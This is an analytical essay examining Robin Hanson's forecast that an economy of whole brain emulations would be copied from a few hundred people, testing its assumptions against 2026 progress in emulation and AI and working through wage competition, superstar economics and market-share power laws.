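# Would an economy of emulated workers be copied from a few hundred people?

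## The forecast and what it assumes

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular person's brain that behaves as that person would. Nobody has built one. To make one, researchers would scan a preserved brain in enough detail to record its cells and the connections between them, then run a model of those cells on a computer. If the scan and the model were good enough, the emulation would remember the person's childhood, have the person's skills and temper, and answer questions much as the person would have. It would also be a computer file, so people could copy it.

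George Mason University economist Robin Hanson has been working out since 1994 what would happen to an economy in which such models are cheap. He concludes that emulations would take over almost all jobs, and that most emulations would be copies of very few people. In an interview with the science journalist John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he described them as "copies descended from a few hundred humans". His forecast depends on a handful of assumptions, one of which looks much weaker in 2026 than it did when he first wrote it down.

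### What an emulation is, and why copies are cheap

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, though writers often use the terms interchangeably. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by running through the same internal causal steps, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model will pick up the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one, because a diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it. An emulation would find the memory or report that there is none.

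Emulations differ from the AI systems now in use in the same way. Engineers make those systems by training, which means adjusting a very large program until it reproduces patterns in text and other data from millions of people. An older ambition in the field was to work out how thinking works and then program it. Emulation would instead copy an existing brain. Hanson, speaking to Horgan, compared it to moving an old program to a new computer. One way to do that is to study the old program, guess how it works and write a new one. The other is to write an emulator, which makes the new machine behave like the old one, and then run the old program unchanged. This works even if nobody understands the program. On Hanson's account, researchers emulating a brain would need to know how each type of cell handles signals, but not how the cells together produce a mind. The emulation would then have everything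 the person had, including desires.

Nearly all the cost falls on the first copy. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, scanning one human brain within a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, one to two thousand laboratory workers, and $1–2 billion in microscope components alone. The wiring data that researchers would extract from the images, including the strength and type of every synapse, would fill about two petabytes, or about a hundred large hard drives. Copying the data is trivial compared with producing it. A second copy needs its own computer, and renting, powering and cooling that computer is the one large expense of adding a worker. The copy needs no childhood or schooling, because it starts with everything the first one knew.

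### From the essay to the book

Hanson's essay *If Uploads Come First*, published in the magazine *Extropy* in 1994, called emulations "uploads" and used a contract lawyer as an example. This emulated lawyer does not much mind whether there are more people like her, and an investor offers to lend the price of a new brain and body for a copy. She will agree if the copy can expect to repay the loan and still have a life worth living. If nobody stops her, she will keep agreeing until lawyers' pay has fallen to the lowest level she thinks worthwhile for a copy. By then many of the other contract lawyers are out of work, and a large share of those who remain are copies of her. Hanson thought that "billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads" might fill almost all the jobs in the economy if scanning a new person stayed very expensive compared with copying an old one, or if computers were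 already so cheap that the earliest emulations could run very fast and gain experience before anyone else arrived.

In the 1994 forecast, the few owed their place largely to a head start and a willingness to work for very little. *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016, revised and enlarged 2018) puts more emphasis on ability. In it, most wages go to the thousand most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies descended from one biological person whose brain was scanned. Members of these clans are about as exceptional, compared with people today, as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. They live mostly in virtual reality, in a few hot and crowded cities, and earn little more than their hardware costs. Most are temporary copies that finish one short task and then end. The whole economy might double every few weeks.

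Hanson's estimate of the number of originals has varied. It was a few dozen in the essay, a thousand in the book, and "the best few hundred humans" in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, where he adds that the whole era may last only a year or two of calendar time. A typical emulation in his scenario thinks a thousand times faster than a human, so the era would seem to its inhabitants to last many centuries.

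Hanson does not claim that any of this is certain or would be good. He told Horgan that if the future deserves a hundred books of scenarios, then every scenario with at least a one percent chance deserves a book, and that this one qualifies. One percent is a low threshold, so readers should treat the book's confident detail with caution. Nearly all of it depends on emulations arriving in the way he supposes.

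### What has to be true

The forecast assumes that emulations are cheap to run as well as cheap to copy. In *The Age of Em*, a recorded talk that shares its title with his book, Hanson lists three technologies that have to mature: fast parallel computers at low prices, scans fine enough to show which cells connect to which, and a good model of every type of brain cell. If the computers stayed expensive, a firm that wanted another accountant would hire a human, however easily it could copy an emulated one.

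The forecast also assumes that nobody can redesign minds. In the talk, Hanson treats an emulation as a black box that its owner can switch on and off, copy, erase, and run fast or slow. Nobody can take one person's ear for music and add it to another person's memories. In the book, he relaxes this a little by allowing about a thousand useful "tweaks", small changes to the software that alter a mind or its performance without redesigning it. Employers look for rare originals only because they cannot create talent themselves. If engineers could rebuild an ordinary mind into an excellent one, it would matter much less whose brain they had started from, and if they could merge minds, it would no longer be clear what counts as a copy of whom. In 1994, Hanson had already named substantial modification and merging, along with competitive human-level AI, as the developments that would end the era.

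Hanson uses supply and demand throughout, which he says in the talk means picturing a world with many buyers and sellers, little regulation and nobody in control. The bioethicist James Hughes attacked the 1994 essay on this ground, calling it a "dismal, elitist utopia", and the two men debated it by email in 2006. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), Hughes says he would favour redistribution, and strong regulation to slow the change if it ever began. Hanson answers that he is describing this future, not recommending it. He says wages could stay far above the cost of making emulations only if governments prevented the vast majority of possible emulations from existing, and selection among them would stop only if governments also severely limited the number of copies of any one person.

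He offers this as a hard fact that Hughes must face, but it can equally be read as describing how the forecast could fail. A cap on copies per original would keep copies of a few hundred people from filling the economy. Hanson replies in the book that such a cap would need strong global coordination and close surveillance, which he thinks would be hard to manage. That is a political judgement, and a reader can disagree with it while accepting all of his economics.

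The last assumption is that emulations arrive before other kinds of AI can do most jobs. Hanson put it in the heading of the essay's first argument, "If A.I. Is Hard". He reasoned that the brain is among the most complex systems known, so designing an equivalent may take a very long time. Computers as powerful as a brain may exist well before anyone can program them to think. In that interval, it would be easier to move existing minds onto the new machines than to write new ones. Human labour would still be worth a great deal then, and emulations would be a cheap way to get more of it. Without that interval, investors would have no reason to make large numbers of copies of anyone.

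### How far brain emulation has come

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the field's goals. Their review covers three lines of work: mapping the brain's wiring, recording its activity, and building models from both.

The mapping has advanced furthest. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, for a millimetre-long roundworm and the adult fruit fly, and they have imaged the whole brain of the larval zebrafish. The cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. The largest dense map of mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human map also covers about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a brain, and people have fully verified only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

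A wiring diagram does not reveal how strongly each cell responds or how it changes, so researchers also need recordings from living brains. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons individually and at the same time. Recordings of zebrafish larvae come closest, at about 80%, but the methods are too slow to catch most individual signals. Existing models are limited as a result. Simulated worms reproduce some basic behaviour, and models of the whole fly brain correctly predict circuits involved in feeding and grooming. Teams have also run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large computer clusters, but these use simplified neurons to show that the hardware can handle the scale, and they do not emulate any person.

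For Hanson's purposes, the most serious gap is learning. The best whole-animal model that *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* could cite in 2026 was BAAIWorm, a simulated worm that cannot learn because its connections are frozen. A frozen human emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but Hanson's workers train for jobs and have careers that feel to them like a century. They also have to be particular people, since the forecast is about which people get copied. According to the paper, current expert forecasts seem to aim only at a generic brain.

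Even that modest target is distant. Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the report, guesses that the first convincing mouse emulation might come in the 2030s and cost about a billion dollars, and that the first human one might come by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic, says they depend on earlier success with smaller animals, and says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years.

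### Which arrives first

Hanson wrote in the book that other AI would be "less than halfway" to human-level ability when emulations arrive. He had been an AI researcher, and he based this on informally asking people with at least twenty years in the field how much of the distance to human-level ability those twenty years had covered. In his talk, he said the typical answer was 5 to 10 percent, with no sign of acceleration. At that pace, covering the whole distance would take two to four centuries.

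This makes the assumption partly checkable. If the pace had held, the ten years since the book came out would have covered between 2.5 and 5 percent of the distance. In 2016 no program could hold an open-ended conversation or write working software from a description in plain English. By late 2026 AI systems do both routinely, solve research-level problems in mathematics, and complete tasks that would take a skilled person hours. I do not know of a sensible scale on which that is only 5 percent of the distance.

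It is hard to think of a sensible scale on which that is a twentieth of the way.

Trained AI systems have also improved fastest at the kind of work Hanson expected emulations to do first, which is awkward for his forecast. He thought the first emulations would have only crude eyes and hands, and so would start in jobs where that hardly matters, such as writing novels and doing mathematics. He expected them to compete with programmers before janitors.

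Hanson was still presenting the emulation scenario this year, in a talk to an audience in Puerto Rico that the Foresight Institute recorded (Hanson 2026, *The Age of EM*). In *AI risk, again*, Hanson (2023) wrote that language models like ChatGPT had "spooked a great many" people, and he opposed those who wanted to slow the technology down. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as placing the next great economic transition "sometime in the next few centuries", if past trends continue.

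Hanson's general view of intelligence makes this less strange. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he holds that intelligence comes from having a great many tools, most of them fairly specific, and that no single insight supplies them all. Someone who believes this can watch a machine master conversation and programming and still think most of the tools are missing. There is no agreed measure of "halfway", so the claim is hard to refute outright.

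But the forecast depends mainly on whether anyone would pay for an emulated worker once one exists, not on the fraction. Price matters as much as ability here. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one emulation would occupy between 10,000 and 40,000 high-end AI chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. It might run at up to five times human speed, so an hour's worth of human thinking would cost at least $4,000. That is far more than a human professional charges, and the paper estimates that AI systems cost orders of magnitude less still. Chips will get cheaper, but that will also lower the cost of other AI. The paper forecasts AI of general human ability within twenty years, and probably within five to ten, which is before even Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation.

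Advanced AI would not lead to emulations immediately, either. Someone would still have to grow neurons for experiments, test the method on mice, and chemically preserve, slice and image a human brain. The memo's estimate for this work is a year or more. Emulations would then enter a labour market already filled by cheaper AI workers. Hanson briefly considers faster progress in AI software as one of several variations on his main scenario, but on present evidence this variation is more likely. His forecast is still coherent as a claim about what would happen if other AI stalled or governments stopped it.

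### Emulation as a safer route

Some people would like to bring that world about. Zanichelli and colleagues list, among the motives for emulation research, the hope that AI with an architecture like our own would be easier to align with human values. A related hope is that copies of trusted people could do a great deal of careful thinking during the dangerous years when others are building more powerful AI.

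The 2026 memo finds the case weak, arguing that an emulation is not obviously more trustworthy than an AI system. If researchers got the rules of learning slightly wrong, the emulation might resemble the original person after long use of a drug, still recognisable but with altered emotions and personality. The proposal would be worthwhile only if emulations greatly reduced the danger and a global moratorium held back other AI long enough for emulation to mature. The memo considers both unlikely.

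A moratorium of that kind would, however, restore Hanson's assumption that other AI can't do most jobs, because governments would have forbidden it. Each additional original would still take another destroyed brain and many more months of microscope time, while each additional copy would need only a computer. The people running such a project would therefore be under pressure to scan very few people and copy them many times, even before employers began comparing wages.

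## How wage competition prices out all but the best originals

Expensive scanning would keep the number of originals low at first. Hanson expects a small number of originals to dominate even after employers have many scanned people to choose from, because wage competition would leave most of those people without work.

### Ana and Ben

Suppose an insurance company needs workers to check claims, and the computer for one emulation costs $1 an hour to rent, power and cool. (That is a round number, far below what the first emulations would cost.) Ana, the best claims checker anyone has scanned, checks 10 claims an hour, and Ben, the next best, checks 9.5. Humans still do most of the work, and the going rate is $3 a claim.

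At that price a copy of Ana brings in $30 an hour and a copy of Ben brings in $28.50, and each costs $1 an hour to run. Both are very profitable, so people make many more of them, along with copies of plenty of slower workers. The extra copies check more claims, and sellers have to cut the price to find buyers. At 20 cents a claim, Ana's copies earn $2 an hour and Ben's earn $1.90, while copies of anyone who checks fewer than 5 claims an hour lose money. At about 10.5 cents Ben's copies only break even, and investors stop making them. Ana's copies still make a profit of about 5 cents an hour, so investors keep adding them until the price falls to 10 cents. A copy of Ana then earns exactly the $1 an hour it costs to run, and a copy of Ben earns 95 cents, so its owner loses 5 cents an hour.

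If each copy of Ben loses five cents an hour, a million copies running day and night would lose $438 million a year. Their owner could end the loss by switching them off and renting the computers to Ana's copies. A human Ben could keep his job by accepting 5 percent less pay than Ana, but the emulated Ben can't, because Ana already earns a subsistence wage, which for an emulation just covers its hardware cost.

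Insurers choose workers by the cost of a checked claim, so accepting lower pay helps a worker compete in the same way as skill does. If Ana insisted on 10 cents an hour above her hardware cost and Ben insisted on nothing, her claims would cost 11 cents and his 10.5, and insurers would fill their jobs with copies of Ben. The contract lawyer in Hanson's 1994 essay won her market by asking for little.

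Prices might take a long time to fall that far. *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* describes two possible states of a market for copyable labour: either the price is high and manufacturers are racing to supply more, or it is low and entrepreneurs are racing to find new uses. In the high-price state, computers would be scarce and would rent for far more than $1. Claims would stay expensive, but Ben would still be outbid. If a claim still sold for $3, the owners of Ana's copies could bid up to $30 an hour for a computer and Ben's owners only $28.50. A reader commenting on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, described the whole emulation economy as this kind of auction, in which each free block of computing time goes to the highest bidder and only the most productive emulations ever win. The narrowing therefore happens even when wages are high, as long as people who want to run the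 best original can bid for every computer.

### What copying adds to the economics of superstars

Human labour markets work differently because Ana can work only so many hours. At 2,000 hours a year, she checks 20,000 claims, so an insurer with 10 million claims would need 500 of her. Since there is only one, the insurer must also hire slower people, and it has to pay enough per claim to attract the slowest person it needs. Ana earns more than Ben, and Ben earns more than the next-fastest worker, but the slower workers still have jobs.

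A few occupations already escape this limit. In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the University of Chicago economist Sherwin Rosen explained why a handful of performers earn enormous sums and dominate their fields. Audiences treat lesser talent as a poor substitute for greater talent, since several mediocre concerts don't add up to an outstanding one. Serving a large audience also takes little more effort than serving a small one, as an author writes a book once whether it sells a thousand copies or a million. Together, these conditions turn small differences in talent into large differences in income. The star still doesn't take the whole market, partly because the product can get worse as the audience grows, as a concert does in a bigger hall.

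Copying workers would extend this to jobs that a recording or broadcast can't do, such as fixing a pipe. Hanson (2012) said in his talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* that each type of task would usually have only a limited number of sources, because an owner can train one robot and make millions of copies.

In one respect, this market would be harsher for the runner-up than Rosen's. Another listener costs a recorded singer almost nothing, so a lesser singer can get by with a small following. But every copy of Ben needs a computer, which rents for as much as Ana's. Because Ben works more slowly, each claim he checks costs more in rent, and he is priced out even if buyers would be just as happy with his work at the same price.

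Rosen's stars get rich, but a copy of Ana earns only $1 an hour if her copies compete with one another. If they bargain together as a clan, they can hold the price just below 10.5 cents, the price at which Ben would return, and each earn an extra 5 cents or so an hour. Hanson estimated how large such leads would be in *Boost For Being Best*, an Overcoming Bias post that drafts new text for the paperback of *The Age of Em*. He treated ability at a task as a random draw, took its spread from today's wage distribution, and asked how the best of 10 billion people would compare with the rest. On his figures, the best person is four to five times as productive as the median person, just over 3 percent more productive than the second best, and 5 percent more productive than the third.

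So the gap between Ana and Ben is a little too large. A clan that used a 3 percent lead for leisure could give each worker about 20 extra minutes in a ten-hour day. If the two best clans agreed on wages and competed only with the third, workers in the best clan would get 30 extra minutes and those in the second would get 10. Hanson thinks these figures are too low, because most real abilities have more extreme outliers than the normal distribution he used. Even so, nearly all the gain from copying Ana would go to buyers, who would pay around 10 cents for what used to cost $3. A few cents an hour on a billion copies would still make whoever owns her scan very rich.

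### What a wage has to cover

The example leaves out the cost of teaching Ana to check claims. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gave a fuller formula for the level to which the wage in each type of job would fall:

wage = hardware cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + the extra payment needed to get two productive emulations to compete for the job

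Hardware cost depends partly on whether an emulation is willing to work through short-lived copies. Hanson told io9 that a copy that works for eight hours and then ends uses a third as much hardware per working hour as one that works for eight and rests for sixteen. At $1 an hour, Ana would cost $3 per working hour, or 30 cents a claim, if she insisted on rest. Ben's claims would cost 10.5 cents if he were content to work through short-lived copies, and that saving would far outweigh Ana's 5 percent advantage in speed.

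The training term depends on how common the job is. Suppose teaching Ana to check claims costs $1 million and each copy then works for 10,000 hours. Training adds $10 to the hourly wage if there are ten copies, 10 cents if there are a thousand, and a hundredth of a cent if there are a million. Common jobs would therefore pay little more than the cost of the hardware, while rare ones could pay much more. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson expected owners to keep this cost down by training a few machines intensely and copying the best trainees.

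In a passage of his book quoted by Econlib, Hanson argued that most of the extra pay people now get for being smart, healthy or good-looking would vanish, because the most skilled emulations could be as plentiful as any others. Today employers hire fewer lawyers than they would like because lawyers cost more than janitors. If both cost the same, employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

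The formula includes the last term because an insurer that depended on Ana's clan alone would have to accept whatever the clan charged. The insurer would like a second clan in the market, but Ben's owner can foresee that if he paid to train Ben, the two clans would undercut each other until the wage barely covered hardware, and he would never get his money back. So someone has to offer him enough to make the risk worthwhile.

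The Overcoming Bias reader who described the auctions doubted that wages could stay above hardware cost. A copy facing deletion would work for any wage that kept it running, whatever price its clan had agreed on, and it would have nothing to lose by breaking the contract. Hanson answered that the clan pays for training and marketing in return for a share of wages, that a member may spin off a copy for a new job only if the job pays enough to cover that share, and that clans without such contracts go bankrupt. This explains why a clan would need the contract, but not how it would enforce it against a desperate copy that had escaped. The dispute hardly affects the number of originals, though, because a copy that undercuts Ana's clan is still a copy of Ana.

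### A thousand scans and a factor of four

In the "Enough Entrants" section of his book, Hanson estimates that once 1,000 humans have become emulations that compete for jobs, and 1,000 useful tweaks exist, almost all wages would be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and its supporting utilities. A thousand originals, each with a choice of a thousand tweaks, make a million variants, and he seems to think every job would then have at least two good candidates willing to work for little.

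His own figures on talent allow a rough check. If the best of 10 billion people is about 4.5 times as productive as the median person, then the best of a thousand randomly chosen people would be a little over twice as productive as the median and about 7 percent more productive than the second best. Firms would choose more carefully, so a thousand scans would probably include people closer to the top. The best clan could charge only a little more than its nearest rival, and a lead in talent alone would raise its wage to perhaps $1.07 when the computer costs $1.

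Most of the room up to $4 must therefore come from other sources, such as the cost of training for rare jobs, payments to second suppliers, or some originals' reluctance to make copies for so little. A factor of four looks like a cautious ceiling on wages, provided the clans compete, but it barely narrows down who would have work, because a copy might earn $4 for two quite different reasons.

One possible reason is market power. Suppose Ana's clan, perhaps together with a few others, limits the number of copies so that checking a claim pays 40 cents. Ana's copies earn $4 an hour and cost $1 to run. Ben's earn $3.80, for a profit of $2.80. Copies of anyone who can check 2.5 claims an hour earn enough to pay for their computer. If the median person is a quarter to a fifth as productive as the best, as Hanson estimates, then between a fifth and a half of all people are fast enough. The share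 would be smaller in difficult jobs. Another reader at Overcoming Bias pointed out that the gap between the best and the median grows with difficulty, and has no limit once half the population can't do the job at all. In ordinary jobs, however, the originals could be nearly as varied as today's workforce.

A price of 40 cents would be hard to sustain, because every clan that could profit at that price would want to add copies. The added output would push the price back towards 10 cents unless the leading clans could keep the others out or bring them into the agreement. Hanson assumes they could not, and in the passage that Econlib quoted he supposes that emulations "have not organized to avoid competing with each other".

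The other possible reason is training. A claim again sells for 40 cents, but each hour of work now has to cover $1 of hardware and $3 of training. Ana's copies earn $4 an hour and break even. Ben needs the same training, so his copies also cost $4 an hour but earn only $3.80. The 20-cent loss is four times what he lost in the original example, and everyone slower than Ben loses more. If his owner had already paid for the training, Ben's copies would keep working until their skills went out of date, because each hour would still bring in more than the $1 of hardware, but nobody would pay to train the next batch. Ben could compete again if he learned faster than Ana and his training cost $2.80 or less per hour of work, but if he sold fewer hours than she did, that hourly cost would rise.

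A high price therefore protects weaker originals only if it exceeds the full cost of the work, including training. Hanson's case for wages above subsistence relies on training and marketing costs, which every rival would also have to pay, so it gives no reason to expect a wide range of originals. The payment to a second supplier helps diversity a little more, since the job then has two originals instead of one.

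### Where the argument fails

The example assumes that a claim checked by Ben is as good as one checked by Ana. In the position paper *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, Zhu (2026) made the same assumption about humans and AI agents and derived a ceiling on human pay. A human's hourly wage cannot exceed the cost of the computing an agent needs for an hour of work, multiplied by the human's productivity relative to the agent's. With Ben as the human and Ana as the agent, the ceiling is 0.95 times $1, or 95 cents, which is what Ben earned above. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reached a similar conclusion for an economy in which machines can do all valuable work. Human wages in that economy approach the value of the computing needed to replace the worker, although people may keep some work that growth does not depend on.

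Zhu then relaxed the assumption. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily buyers swap one kind of labour for another. It is infinite if the two are interchangeable and zero if buyers need both in fixed proportions. Zhu's equation can also be applied to Ana and Ben when each of their copies earns exactly its $1 hardware cost. The number of Ben's copies for each of Ana's is then 0.95 raised to the power of the elasticity. The table shows the results for Ben and for an original half as productive as Ana.

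| Elasticity of substitution | Copies of Ben per 100 of Ana | Copies of the half-as-productive original per 100 of Ana |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 25 |
| 10 | 60 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 8 | practically none |
| 100 | 0.6 | practically none |

Ben's copies disappear only if buyers treat the two of them as nearly identical. Even at an elasticity of 10, which is high, he has 60 copies for every 100 of hers, while the much slower worker has almost none. Differences between minds would thus protect people close to the top far more than ordinary workers.

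Nobody can measure the elasticity of substitution between emulations, because none exist. It would presumably be very high for checking claims and lower where a second opinion is worth paying for. In 1994 Hanson wrote that a large family of copies might be at a disadvantage in trades where creativity is valued, because its members would think alike. He expected the opposite in contract law, because a large number of standardised workers would find it easier to build a reputation. The best original might also differ by occupation, which would slow the narrowing of the range of originals across the economy.

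A minimum wage would keep pay from falling below a set level, but it wouldn't stop the best originals from displacing the rest. Suppose the law required $2 an hour and was perfectly enforced. The insurer would pay 20 cents for a claim processed by a copy of Ana and 21 cents for one processed by a copy of Ben, so it would still choose Ana. There would be fewer copies and they would be better paid, but they would still be Ana's. Hanson agreed in the io9 interview that such laws could raise wages, but he expected places that passed them to lose business to places that did not. He also expected employers to evade the laws with hidden copies, so enforcement might have to be draconian.

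A limit on the number of copies per original would help some of the less productive originals. If the law allowed a million copies of each person and insurers needed a billion workers, they would have to hire copies of at least a thousand people, and the slowest of them would set the price, just as the slowest human does today. On Hanson's assumptions about talent, the thousandth-best person out of 10 billion is about three-quarters as productive as the best, so processing a claim would cost about 13 cents rather than 10.

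Hanson warned in IEEE Spectrum that without global and draconian enforcement, laws against cheap robots would produce a "sprawling, unruly black market". He was discussing laws that would ban robots altogether or allow only those created with enough wealth to live in leisure. Under such laws, claims might still sell for $3, and a smuggled copy of Ana would make a profit of $29 an hour. If the law instead limited the number of copies per original and left other originals free to enter, the smuggled copy would make about 33 cents an hour. Smugglers would have much less reason to break this law, so it might be easier to enforce than the ones he dismissed. Governments would still be tempted to ignore the limit, because any country that did could undersell the others by a quarter.

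## Why a few hundred: what sets the number of originals

Ana's clan ends up checking nearly all claims if insurers don't care whose copies do it. The total number of clans depends on how often the same person is best at several kinds of work. If Ana were also the best person scanned for every other job, copies of her could fill the whole economy. If every kind of work had a different best person, there would be at least as many clans as kinds of work. Hanson's estimate of a few hundred falls between these extremes. He bases it on a comparison of clans with brands and a guess about whom people would like to deal with.

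### Clans as brands

In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson expected a few clans to dominate each occupation, much as a few firms now dominate each product category. His evidence comes from power laws, which describe how many groups there are of each size. If city sizes follow a power law, the number of cities above a given size shrinks by the same proportion each time that size doubles, and the tail exponent measures how fast. Each doubling leaves a quarter as many cities if the exponent is two, half as many if it is one, and about 70 percent as many if it is one half.

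When the exponent is one, cities of one to two million people hold about as many people in total as cities of two to four million. Above one, most people live in the smaller cities, and below one, most live in the few largest. Hanson puts the exponent at about two for the sizes of human families in the past, and at about one for today's cities, nations and firms, whose members can rise and fall together. People who share a surname mostly succeed or fail separately, but a clan with a common reputation would behave more like a firm.

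The table shows what the exponent would mean for an occupation with ten clans whose sizes follow a pure power law. The last column gives the effective number, which is the number of equal-sized clans that would be just as concentrated. It equals one divided by the sum of the squares of the clans' shares. Four clans with a quarter of the work each have an effective number of 4. If one of the four has 97 percent and the others have 1 percent each, the effective number is about 1.06.

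| Tail exponent | Largest clan's share | Three largest clans' share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 46% | 8.6 |
| 1 | 34% | 63% | 5.5 |
| ½ | 65% | 88% | 2.2 |

Hanson thinks a product category usually resembles the bottom row. He relied on *Some Empirical Regularities in Market Shares* (2006), in which Kohli and Sah fitted curves to the market shares of 1,171 brands in 91 categories of food and sporting goods. Hanson reported that the exponent was below one in 83 percent of the 48 categories with a statistically significant estimate. No brand had more than 75 percent of its market. He concluded that a few big firms hold most of the market in most categories, but that one firm seldom holds all of it.

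The brand data support this less firmly than the 83 percent suggests. Kohli and Sah's formula makes a brand's share proportional to (a + rank)^−b, where a and b are constants that differ between categories. Hanson's exponent is roughly 1/b, and he leaves out a, which can matter more. In one food category with 21 brands, the fitted curve gives the leading brand only about 15 percent of sales and the second 12 percent, and the effective number of brands is 13. Because b is 3.35, Hanson's exponent would be 0.3, which suggests a near-monopoly, but it leaves out an a of almost 17. In another category, with five brands, the leading brand outsells the next by more than thirty to one, although the exponent is a moderate 1.3.

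The data also count brands rather than firms, and one firm may own several, so Hanson's firms could be more concentrated than the figures show. The food sales come from a single American urban market between 1993 and 1995. Many breakfast brands also survive because shoppers have different tastes, and insurers don't have such varied tastes in claims checking, which suggests there would be fewer clans than brands.

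How widely a researcher draws a category probably changes the answer too. *The size-rank relationship for market shares of consumer packaged goods* started from the expectation that shares would fit an exponent of one better in broad categories than in their subdivisions. "Office work" and "checking water-damage claims" might likewise have very different numbers of leading clans. Concentration also varies between markets. *Category–level drivers of the market share–rank power law relationship* examined 790 categories and found more equal shares where shoppers bought in high volume or shops ran many promotions, and less equal ones where prices were high.

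Only a fairly modest part of Hanson's comparison holds up. Markets often have several sellers of unequal size where simple price competition would leave one, and occupations would probably also have several originals, with unequal numbers of copies.

### The people everyone knows

Hanson's other argument is mainly about familiarity, not skill. Foragers dealt mostly with people they had known for years, and he thinks emulations might return to that habit. An emulation that had worked with Ana's copies for decades would know what to expect from another one, even if the two had never met. In the same post, Hanson suggested that being one of the few hundred "types" that most people know well might bring large advantages. In his summary of the book, the leading clans each go by a single name, such as "John", and discriminate against less common clans.

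Even a mild preference of this kind could keep out a better worker. Suppose Cara is a newcomer who checks 10.3 claims an hour to Ana's 10. Her claims would cost about 9.7 cents each instead of 10. The insurer knows which mistakes Ana makes and which instructions she misreads, and if that knowledge is worth more than 0.3 cents a claim, Cara doesn't get the work. Hanson expects the best person in the world to lead the second best by about the same 3 percent.

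The argument explains why well-known clans would have an advantage, but not why there would be a few hundred of them. Hanson gives no measurement of how many people an emulation could know well. The book's *Introduction* puts forager bands at roughly 20 to 50 people and the communities of most farmers at 500 to 2,000, so a few hundred falls between the two. Even if each emulation could know only a few hundred types, the economy could have more. Emulations working in insurance might know one few hundred and those working in hospitals another, unless everybody benefited from knowing the same ones.

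Hanson expects most emulations to live in a handful of cities, which would help them form a shared set of acquaintances. He also expects firms to copy whole teams, whose members then work and socialise mainly with each other. An emulation in such a team could get through most days knowing only a dozen people.

### Occupations, clans and overlap

Hanson's comparison with firms contains another idea that bears on the total. If a few firms dominate each category, the economy as a whole might be expected to have an exponent below one as well, but firms overall have an exponent near one. He explains this by supposing that categories vary in size and that firms suffer when they handle too many at once. The same limit would apply to people. The number of clans therefore depends on how many occupations each clan can manage:

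number of clans = occupations × clans in each occupation ÷ occupations per clan

The numbers below are invented for illustration, and Hanson does not use this formula. Official American statistics divide work into roughly a thousand occupations.

| Occupations | Clans in each | Occupations per clan | Clans in the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 10 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
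| 1,000 | 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 2 | 1,500 |
| 5,000 | 3 | 10 | 1,500 |

Several of these rows are defensible, so "a few hundred" is best read as a plausible order of magnitude. The last row is the least convincing, because the number of originals depends on how many different kinds of talent the economy needs. Splitting claims checking into five narrower occupations would create more occupations, but Ana would probably be the best at all five, so the number of occupations per clan would rise too.

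Hanson's own figure has varied between a few hundred and a thousand. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of his book, gave a few hundred as the more likely figure and a thousand as the upper end.

The choice between 300 and 1,000 originals matters less than it seems. If clan sizes across the economy followed an exponent of one, as firm sizes do, the largest of 300 clans would supply about 16 percent of all workers and the ten largest almost half. (Hanson thought that no clan would supply more than a third.) The effective number of clans, meaning the number of equal-sized clans that would give the same concentration, would be about 24. With 1,000 clans it would be about 34. Most of the extra 700 would be tiny, though in an economy of a trillion emulations even a tiny clan could have a hundred million members.

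### How many jobs one person could win

Economists usually expect everyone to find some work through comparative advantage. Suppose Ana can check 10 claims an hour or draft 4 contracts, while Ben can check 9.5 claims or draft 2 contracts. Ana is better at both jobs, but today she would draft contracts and leave the claims to Ben, because her hours are scarce and worth more in contracts. If Ana could be copied, the limited resource would be computers instead of her hours, and a computer would get more done running Ana than Ben on either job. To be worth running, Ben would need to be the best at something, or close to it.

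So the size of the pool depends on how often the best person at one job is also the best at another. Hanson's figures on talent suggest that a few brilliant people could not do everything. His comparison of emulations with humans would suggest the opposite if it also applied to originals. He told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that emulations are so similar to humans that if they were much better at any jobs, they would probably be better at almost all of them.

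An employer with ten jobs to fill could copy ten specialists, each the best in the world at one job, or the one person with the best average across all ten. By Hanson's figures, the gap between that generalist and the specialists depends on the correlation between abilities, which is 1 if everyone ranks the same in every job and 0 if skill at one job doesn't predict skill at another.

| Correlation between the ten jobs | How far the best generalist trails the specialists |
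|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 32% |

Ben lost his job over a 5 percent difference. A clan could therefore keep ten closely related occupations, such as checking ten types of insurance claim, but a clan spread over law, plumbing and fiction would lose to specialists in each. If most occupations need fairly different abilities, ten per clan is too high an estimate, and the economy might have a thousand clans or more.

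This assumes employers can find the specialists among 10 billion people. With only a thousand random scans to choose from, the specialists would be less extreme, and at a correlation of 0.8 the best generalist would trail them by about 7 percent instead of 13. Scanning few people therefore favours generalists, and the first originals might each cover many jobs that they would later lose to specialists.

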